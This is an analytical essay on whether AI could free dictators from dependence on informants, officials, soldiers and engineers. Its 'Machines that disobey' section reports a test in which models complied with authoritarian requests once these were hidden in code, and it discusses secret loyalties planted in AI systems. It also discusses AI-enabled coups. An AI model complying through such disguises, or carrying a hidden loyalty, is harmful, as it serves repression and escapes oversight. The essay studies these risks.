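Harari suggested that AI could turn the dictator's habit of concentrating information into an advantage. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in Foreign Affairs in 2022 that officials in autocracies falsify data whenever their careers depend on the figures, as Soviet factory managers did, and that machine learning does not remove this motive. They added that autocracies are worse at correcting the biases that machine learning introduces, because fewer people can criticise the results in public.

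These biases can reinforce themselves. For example, two districts might have equal numbers of dissidents, but a zealous police chief in the first has made 20 political arrests while the chief in the second has made ten. A model trained on these arrests sends 20 officers to the first district and ten to the second. If each officer makes one arrest a year, next year's figures are again 20 and ten, and the model appears to have been right. In a country with independent newspapers and courts, someone might eventually point out that the difference came from one chief's zeal.

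Farrell, Newman and Wallace warn that a "false appearance of consensus" could hide divisions in society from rulers until it is too late. A model could accurately summarise millions of cautious posts and wrongly report that the public is content. Farrell later described the essay's boldly stated arguments as plausibility claims, and he thinks Yang's experiment supports them. The experiment shows that self-censorship can make a model worse at spotting dissent. But Yang did not test whether leaders who rely on such models misjudge the public more than leaders who rely on officials' reports, and the officials' reports may be worse.

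AI could even let rulers bypass some of the officials who lie. In the first weeks of Covid-19, Wuhan's mayor had reason to silence doctors. If a model in Beijing had been scanning messages between hospital staff, the central government might have learned of the outbreak without waiting for the mayor. This would work only if local officials could not tamper with the data first, and if the people running the model were willing to pass on bad news.

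The models may be another source of error. Under a Chinese standard issued in 2025, providers of generative AI should exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". Yang was also joint first author of a study of how state media affect chatbots. He explained in UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* that small changes to the training data led to systematically different answers to the same political question. An official who asks such a model what the public thinks may partly get back the government's own propaganda. Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek had refused to answer or made mistakes when she used it on some Chinese legal documents. A security service could avoid part of this problem by using an uncensored model, if its superiors allowed it.

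Rulers can also learn about discontent without AI. Gehlbach and colleagues show in a model that elections with limited competition can reveal some of it in a controlled way, and a ruler may be able to use that information to repress more. Bulgaria's ruling party learned a good deal from complaints. In both cases people have a reason to reveal what they want, which they lack when they know software is reading their posts.

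### Messages, movements and newer models

Public posts are also among the least revealing data a modern state has. People say more in private messages, and they find it harder to disguise where they go, whom they phone and what they buy. Someone who praises the government on Weibo can still be tracked to a secret meeting. After the White Paper protests, Chinese police traced even people who had covered their faces, according to Ryan and colleagues.

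This weakens Yang's argument more when a regime wants to identify organisers, who have to communicate and meet, than when it wants to learn what the public thinks. People who know that WeChat deletes jokes about Xi will be careful there too. A woman who hates the government but goes to work and buys groceries produces the same records as a neighbour who supports it.

Newer models may also need fewer local examples. Yang had his main results by mid-2023, before Chinese police and platforms widely adopted large language models. Current models are trained on a great deal of uncensored text from other countries, and an official can describe in ordinary language what to look for, such as "complaints about unpaid wages that mention a date and a place", instead of supplying thousands of labelled posts. These models could probably also work out many new puns from context, although Yang's experiment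 does not show how many.

So the gap Yang found has probably narrowed for widely spoken languages. The job advertisements suggest it had not closed by 2025, since companies were still paying people to interpret satire and coded speech, but Ryan and colleagues expect better technology to reduce that need. The gap is likely to remain widest in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, whose speakers the Chinese government most distrusts, because there is much less text in those languages for a model to learn from.

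### Deterrence through belief

Because deterrence depends on what people believe, surveillance can discourage protest even when it works badly. Someone who values joining a protest at 10 and would lose 100 if caught will stay at home if the chance of being caught seems higher than 10 per cent. If the police catch 2 per cent of protesters but most people think they catch 30 per cent, most will stay at home. Truex thinks many people in China now feel they might be watched at any moment.

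Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. They consider it fragile because people who see a camera fail or an official misuse a health code may stop believing that the system sees everything, and their fear may turn to anger. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

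That research is weak support for a claim about police states, because ignoring a surveillance system can lead to prison, whereas ignoring a forecasting program risks only a bad forecast. People who see a neighbour wrongly detained could become more afraid and might avoid anything that looks remotely like dissent. Mistakes would weaken deterrence mainly if they became so common or so random that staying out of politics no longer kept people safe.

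Governments can also make the bluff more believable by catching a few people and publicising it, which costs much less than watching everyone. But the fear this creates worsens the dictator's information problem. He can accept that as long as fear keeps people from protesting, but if it stops working, he will have had little warning.

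## Whether AI can replace the people a dictator depends on

Once people stop being afraid, a ruler needs soldiers who will fire on them and officials who will keep working. Hasina and Assad both fell when their soldiers would not fight for them. AI that only reads messages leaves a ruler just as dependent on such people. AI that did their work could end that dependence, and some AI researchers and company leaders fear that a dictatorship could then last for a very long time. Their argument has three premises:

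1. Dictatorships fall when soldiers, police, officials or members of the elite refuse orders, change sides or act together against the ruler.
2. AI will let a ruler watch these people too closely for them to do any of this, or will do their work instead.
3. Once these people cannot bring the ruler down, nothing else can.

### Who makes the argument

In a passage that Truex quotes from *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that today's autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. AI-enabled autocracies, he argued, would not have those limits. He expects such regimes to be "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow", which is a weaker claim than saying they would be permanent.

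Amodei has the same worry about democracies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of exaggerating such risks to win regulation that would hurt its competitors.

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher explains how staff restrain an institution. Employees may refuse an illegal task, and those who comply may still tell the public. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under a direct order. A commander with a fully automated army would face none of these obstacles.

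*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is mainly about how a small group could seize power, for example by using an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders. Davidson puts the risk of such a seizure at about 10 per cent over the next 30 years (The Cognitive Revolution, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*), but his estimate doesn't cover how long the group would then keep power.

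The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho extends the worry to the economy in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He explores a "tail risk" (an unlikely but very bad outcome) in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with human-level abilities across most mental work) concentrates the global economy in few hands and breaks democratic institutions. Ordinary people can hurt a ruler by striking because the economy needs their work. If machines could do that work, people would lose that power too.

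### Longer rule and permanent rule

Writing on Econlib in 2008, long before current AI systems, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed at a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more.

Caplan's *What the Future Holds* asks whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He thinks succession is the key to lasting longer, because the Soviet Union and China both became milder after Stalin and Mao died. A regime could try to raise successors without exposure to foreign ideas, but it would fall behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are technology that solves the succession problem and political movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals.

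*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the strongest claim, that AGI would make it technically feasible to store a detailed set of goals without error and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions of years or more. Digital copies and error correction would prevent the drift in goals that occurs when one generation replaces another. But this claim is only about feasibility, and it assumes that the institution is already strong enough to defeat any outside threat. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by 80,000 Hours, treats gaining that strength as a serious obstacle, since a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

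Simple arithmetic shows how different longer rule is from permanent rule. From 2001 to 2017 the average dictatorship had a 3.7 per cent risk of collapse each year. If the risk stays constant, the chances of lasting are as follows:

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 2% | practically none |
| 0.37% | 69% | 2% |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% |

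If AI removed 90 per cent of the risk of collapse, most dictatorships would outlive everyone now living under them, but very few would last a thousand years. For a dictatorship to have an even chance of lasting that long, AI would have to remove about 98 per cent of the risk, including the risk from foreign armies. AI could therefore make dictatorship much worse for several generations without making it permanent.

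### Whether regimes fall because people refuse

Refusal to obey a ruler matters in elections and protests as well as in coups and mutinies. An election can remove a ruler only if officials count the votes and the police do not arrest the winner. Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes how Hungarians voted out a powerful incumbent whose government had become increasingly autocratic, and how young protesters in Nepal forced their leader from office. Either leader might have stayed in power if enough people had been willing to break the law for him.

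However, troops often refuse orders only after a regime has already weakened. East Germany's security forces held back after the country had lost Soviet support and many of its workers, and Assad's army dissolved after his foreign allies had left. Obedient troops would not have solved the problems that led people to protest or rebel. But a government whose troops obey can rule a poor and unhappy country for decades, as North Korea's has. The premise is therefore mostly right, with foreign invasion as the clearest exception.

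### Watching subordinates

In a Foreign Affairs article of autumn 2026, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier describe two ways AI could free a ruler from unreliable subordinates. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises them as monitoring, in which AI watches the people who work for the ruler, and substitution, in which AI does their jobs.

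AI that monitors officials or replaces them would ease a dictator's trade-off between loyalty and competence. A general who wins wars is also well placed to lead a coup, so dictators often appoint loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. Greitens described a similar trade-off in how rulers organise their security services. A ruler who could watch a talented general closely enough, or replace him with a machine, could have competence without the danger of a coup.

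China has tried monitoring officials by computer. Its Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Soviet ministries had similarly blocked a national computer network. A ruler who needs officials to run the country cannot easily impose a system that most of them oppose.

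Monitoring junior staff meets less resistance. The sociologist Han Zhang describes a "two-layer panopticon" in China, where one layer of digital surveillance watches the public and another watches the street-level workers who are supposed to act on what the first layer finds. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, many of these workers used to avoid tedious or risky parts of the job, and their superiors had little way of knowing. Grid workers now carry smartphones that track their movements, and they must upload live photos to prove they are on patrol.

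Zhang's team used 51,611 government procurement contracts to identify which cities had bought each kind of surveillance. Protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities that monitored their grid workers digitally. Zhang argues that monitoring these workers is also cheaper than watching the whole population and more acceptable to the public.

The finding fits the idea that acting on information is often the weak step, and that AI can strengthen that step without replacing anyone. But a statistically significant decrease can still be small. A city that starts tracking its grid workers may also be tightening control in other ways that could explain the decrease. Zhang's claim that the government has solved the shirking problem therefore goes further than this evidence supports.

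Tracked workers may still hide what they hear. Some Chinese surveillance agents face penalties under a ten-point system, according to an article from the Social Science Research Council. They lose one point for skipping regular visits to people on the watch list and two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action. An agent who hears of a brewing protest too late to stop it therefore has good reason to keep quiet and hope it comes to nothing.

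The same article finds that physical and digital surveillance both reduce protest. Human agents know what worries particular residents and can adapt what they say to each one. Software can find a man who is angry about his pension, but a neighbour who has known him for ten years may be better at persuading him not to march.

Many guards still do very little. The Diplomat (2023) describes Chinese security guards who looked at passengers' bags without trying to see what was inside, and who hurried people past the scanners at rush hour. According to the article, such workers are not only placeholders until AI arrives, because the party wants ordinary people to take part in security work.

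### Why it is harder to watch an army

A city can easily track its grid workers, partly because it can replace them. A soldier who refuses to fire is harder to control, because the ruler needs other armed people to punish him.

Suppose a battalion of 500 has military police who can arrest 20 people a day. If five soldiers refuse an order, a monitoring system identifies them and the police jail them by evening. If 300 refuse, the system still identifies them all, but the police cannot arrest that many and may have joined them. Assad's intelligence officers were in this position in December 2024, when they threatened men who were already leaving.

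Monitoring should work better against plots that take time. Officers who plan a coup have to find each other, agree on a date and move troops, and each step may leave a record. But a crowd of conscripts can decide to go home within an hour. If this is right, AI will reduce the risk of coups more than the risk of sudden mass refusal. Coups were already rare by the 2000s, however, so there is a limit to how much preventing them could prolong the average dictatorship.

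Civil servants resist more quietly, by delaying an order or leaking it. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that they can do this because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. AI is making them easier to observe by merging and analysing records that were once held in separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa wants stronger legal protection for civil servants. This could help in a democracy whose leader is trying to dismantle it, but an established dictator can ignore such laws.

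Closer monitoring could also worsen the dictator's information problem, because an official who knows that software reads his messages may stop writing that a policy is failing.

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, objects that a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey, however much AI lets the ruler see. This is a strong point against the monitoring half of the argument, but it does not apply to a regime that no longer needs henchmen.

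### What AI can and cannot yet replace

Some governments say they want to replace much of their staff. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister told a forum in Moscow that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are plans, and the officials announcing them have reason to sound ambitious.

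AI has gone furthest in replacing people whose jobs consist of handling words and images. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that police will never search their homes. An artificial presenter will also never protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she walked onto a live Russian news programme with an anti-war sign. AI can also do much of the work of censors and analysts.

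*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) concludes that AI will not fully govern people any time soon, but that governments already use it to govern. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *From Democracies to Autocracies* by tracing six AI systems from design to use, including the policing platform in Xinjiang and Russia's Sfera system. Developers, administrators and users all shaped what these systems did.

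However, those people did not necessarily restrain the systems. Sania and colleagues found that users often failed to follow the rules for human oversight, which made the oversight meaningless. A ruler may therefore gain much of the benefit of replacing his staff while they are still in their jobs. An officer who might hesitate to choose whom to arrest may find it easier to arrest someone a computer has chosen.

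Physical force is much harder to automate. Armed drones can kill people in a square, but they cannot search a block of flats, guard a prison or arrest one organiser in a crowd. A ruler who had only drones would have to rely on indiscriminate repression, which tends to create new opponents. Drones also need people to repair, arm and launch them. No government is known to have an automated force that can police a city.

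But partial automation could matter long before that. Suppose clearing a capital takes 20,000 soldiers, and only 2 per cent of an army of 100,000 would fire on a crowd. The ruler has 2,000 willing soldiers and loses the city. If each of them could direct ten machines, each as useful as a soldier, the 2,000 would be enough. The ruler would only have to automate enough of the army to reduce the number of people he needs to the number who will obey. Iran's use of foreign militias served a similar purpose without any new technology.

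### The engineers

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that AI can replace the people a dictator depends on, mainly because AI systems also need staff. A small group of engineers has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Rome's emperors and later sold the throne to the highest bidder.

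The engineers who run a surveillance system could choose which threats the ruler hears about and change whom the system flags for arrest. In 2023 Vladimir Putin relied on his security services for news when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his men towards Moscow. A future ruler might rely instead on software that sorts intercepted calls and camera footage. An engineer who had made a deal with the rebels could delay the alerts by a few hours.

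Russia's government already treats its IT specialists with care. When they began to leave after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it deferred their conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes, and it later excused them from mobilisation. It had to keep a large pool of specialists content because it could not know in advance which ones it would need. Many of these measures would also make sense if the government just wanted a software industry, so they are only indirect evidence that the Kremlin fears its engineers.

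A few hundred engineers are easier to pay well, house in one place and watch than 100,000 soldiers. They also do not have to look at the people they are helping to repress, so fewer of them may refuse. A ruler would still depend on the engineers, as Gunitsky argues, but might reasonably prefer that to depending on an army. That dependence would shrink further if AI could maintain itself, which one prominent AI researcher told Gunitsky would happen soon.

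Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI systems, so they will often depend on foreigners. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the UAE's plans. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A police force that relied on those models would have suddenly lost access to them.

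However, Gunitsky points out that rulers have long hired foreign guards because they have no local loyalties. Byzantine emperors did so, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor's company half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. A government can also run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. The model may be less capable, but no foreign company can switch it off.

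### Machines that disobey

A ruler who replaces people with AI models might still face refusals, because models can refuse requests. *The Dictatorship Eval* tested whether leading models resist authoritarian requests. Some refused when the tester asked directly, but all complied when the tester hid the request in code. At present, a model's refusals are a weak substitute for a soldier's refusal to obey orders, and a government that controls a model can try to train it not to refuse.

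Hidden disobedience might worry a ruler more. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone could give an AI system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. They discuss this as a way to seize power, but it would also threaten a dictator whose army ran on software that someone else had trained. Even without sabotage, a system can misunderstand its orders or make the prediction errors that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe.

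Errors are more dangerous when all the machines share them. If each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing to obey, about 900 will obey. If 1,000 machines run copies of one model, and that model has a 10 per cent chance of failing in an unfamiliar situation, there is a 10 per cent chance that they will all fail together and leave the ruler without an army. He could reduce this risk by using several different models, but he would then need more engineers.

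In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch makes the broader claim that autonomous AI is escaping the control of law and the state, and that even the strictest authoritarian governments will be unable to hold it to account. His argument is mostly about legal concepts such as responsibility and intention, which do not apply well to machines. A dictator needs these concepts less, since he can have a system switched off without proving that it broke a law. Veitch's warning becomes more relevant if the government cannot function without the system.

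### Succession, war and money

An automated army makes succession harder in one respect. If the machines obey only the ruler, nobody can command them when he dies, and his deputies may fight over the controls. If several deputies can command them, any one deputy can use them for a coup. Existing regimes manage succession through parties and families, which is how power passed from Ali Khamenei to his son in Iran. Those arrangements still depend on people keeping an agreement.

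Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AGI could avoid the problem of succession by continuing to pursue a ruler's goals after his death. The system would have to understand what he wanted and keep to it in circumstances he never imagined. Nobody knows how to verify that a system would do this for a few decades, let alone for millions of years.

AI could also weaken Caplan's point about rivals. A closed country falls behind partly because its scientists cannot exchange ideas freely with others. If AI did most of the research, the regime could isolate its people and still keep up. But its rivals would have AI too, and probably more of it if they were richer. A regime with nothing to fear from its own people could still lose a war to a strong foreign state.

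Economic failure is less of a separate danger, because it has often brought down governments by leaving them unable to pay soldiers or satisfy the public. Machines do not need wages, so a bankrupt ruler with an automated force might last longer than Bulgaria's communists did. He would still have to buy chips, spare parts and electricity, and sanctions could cut off some of these. The premise that nothing else could bring down such a ruler is the weakest of the three, mainly because of war.

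### What history can say about each role

Past dictatorships are a fairly good guide to how AI would serve as an informant. They differed greatly in how much they knew, from East Germany, where the Stasi had a dense network of informants, to Iraq, whose files had large gaps. But all of them had to pass information to people who could act on it. AI may collect and analyse far more than any of them did, but its reports still go to the same kinds of people.

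In the tram example, all five steps succeeded only about 33 per cent of the time. If AI made collection, storage, analysis and reporting perfect, that would rise to 80 per cent, the chance that the police act. But if the police are so disaffected that they carry out only one order in ten, the success rate cannot exceed 10 per cent, even with perfect information.

Every dictatorship so far has relied on human enforcers, so there is little historical evidence about AI enforcers. Researchers can use data on past dictatorships to estimate what happens when a regime has more secret police or more internet censorship, but not what happens when it needs no soldiers. The nearest comparison is with mercenaries and palace guards, who could still bargain, desert or choose a new ruler.

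The fall of well-informed regimes therefore does not show that AI poses little danger. East Germany's leaders fell despite their surveillance files, partly because the security forces held back from using force. The more often such refusals have decided whether a regime survived, the more a ruler would gain from machines that cannot refuse. The first direct evidence will probably come when a government that has automated part of its security forces orders them to clear a crowd.
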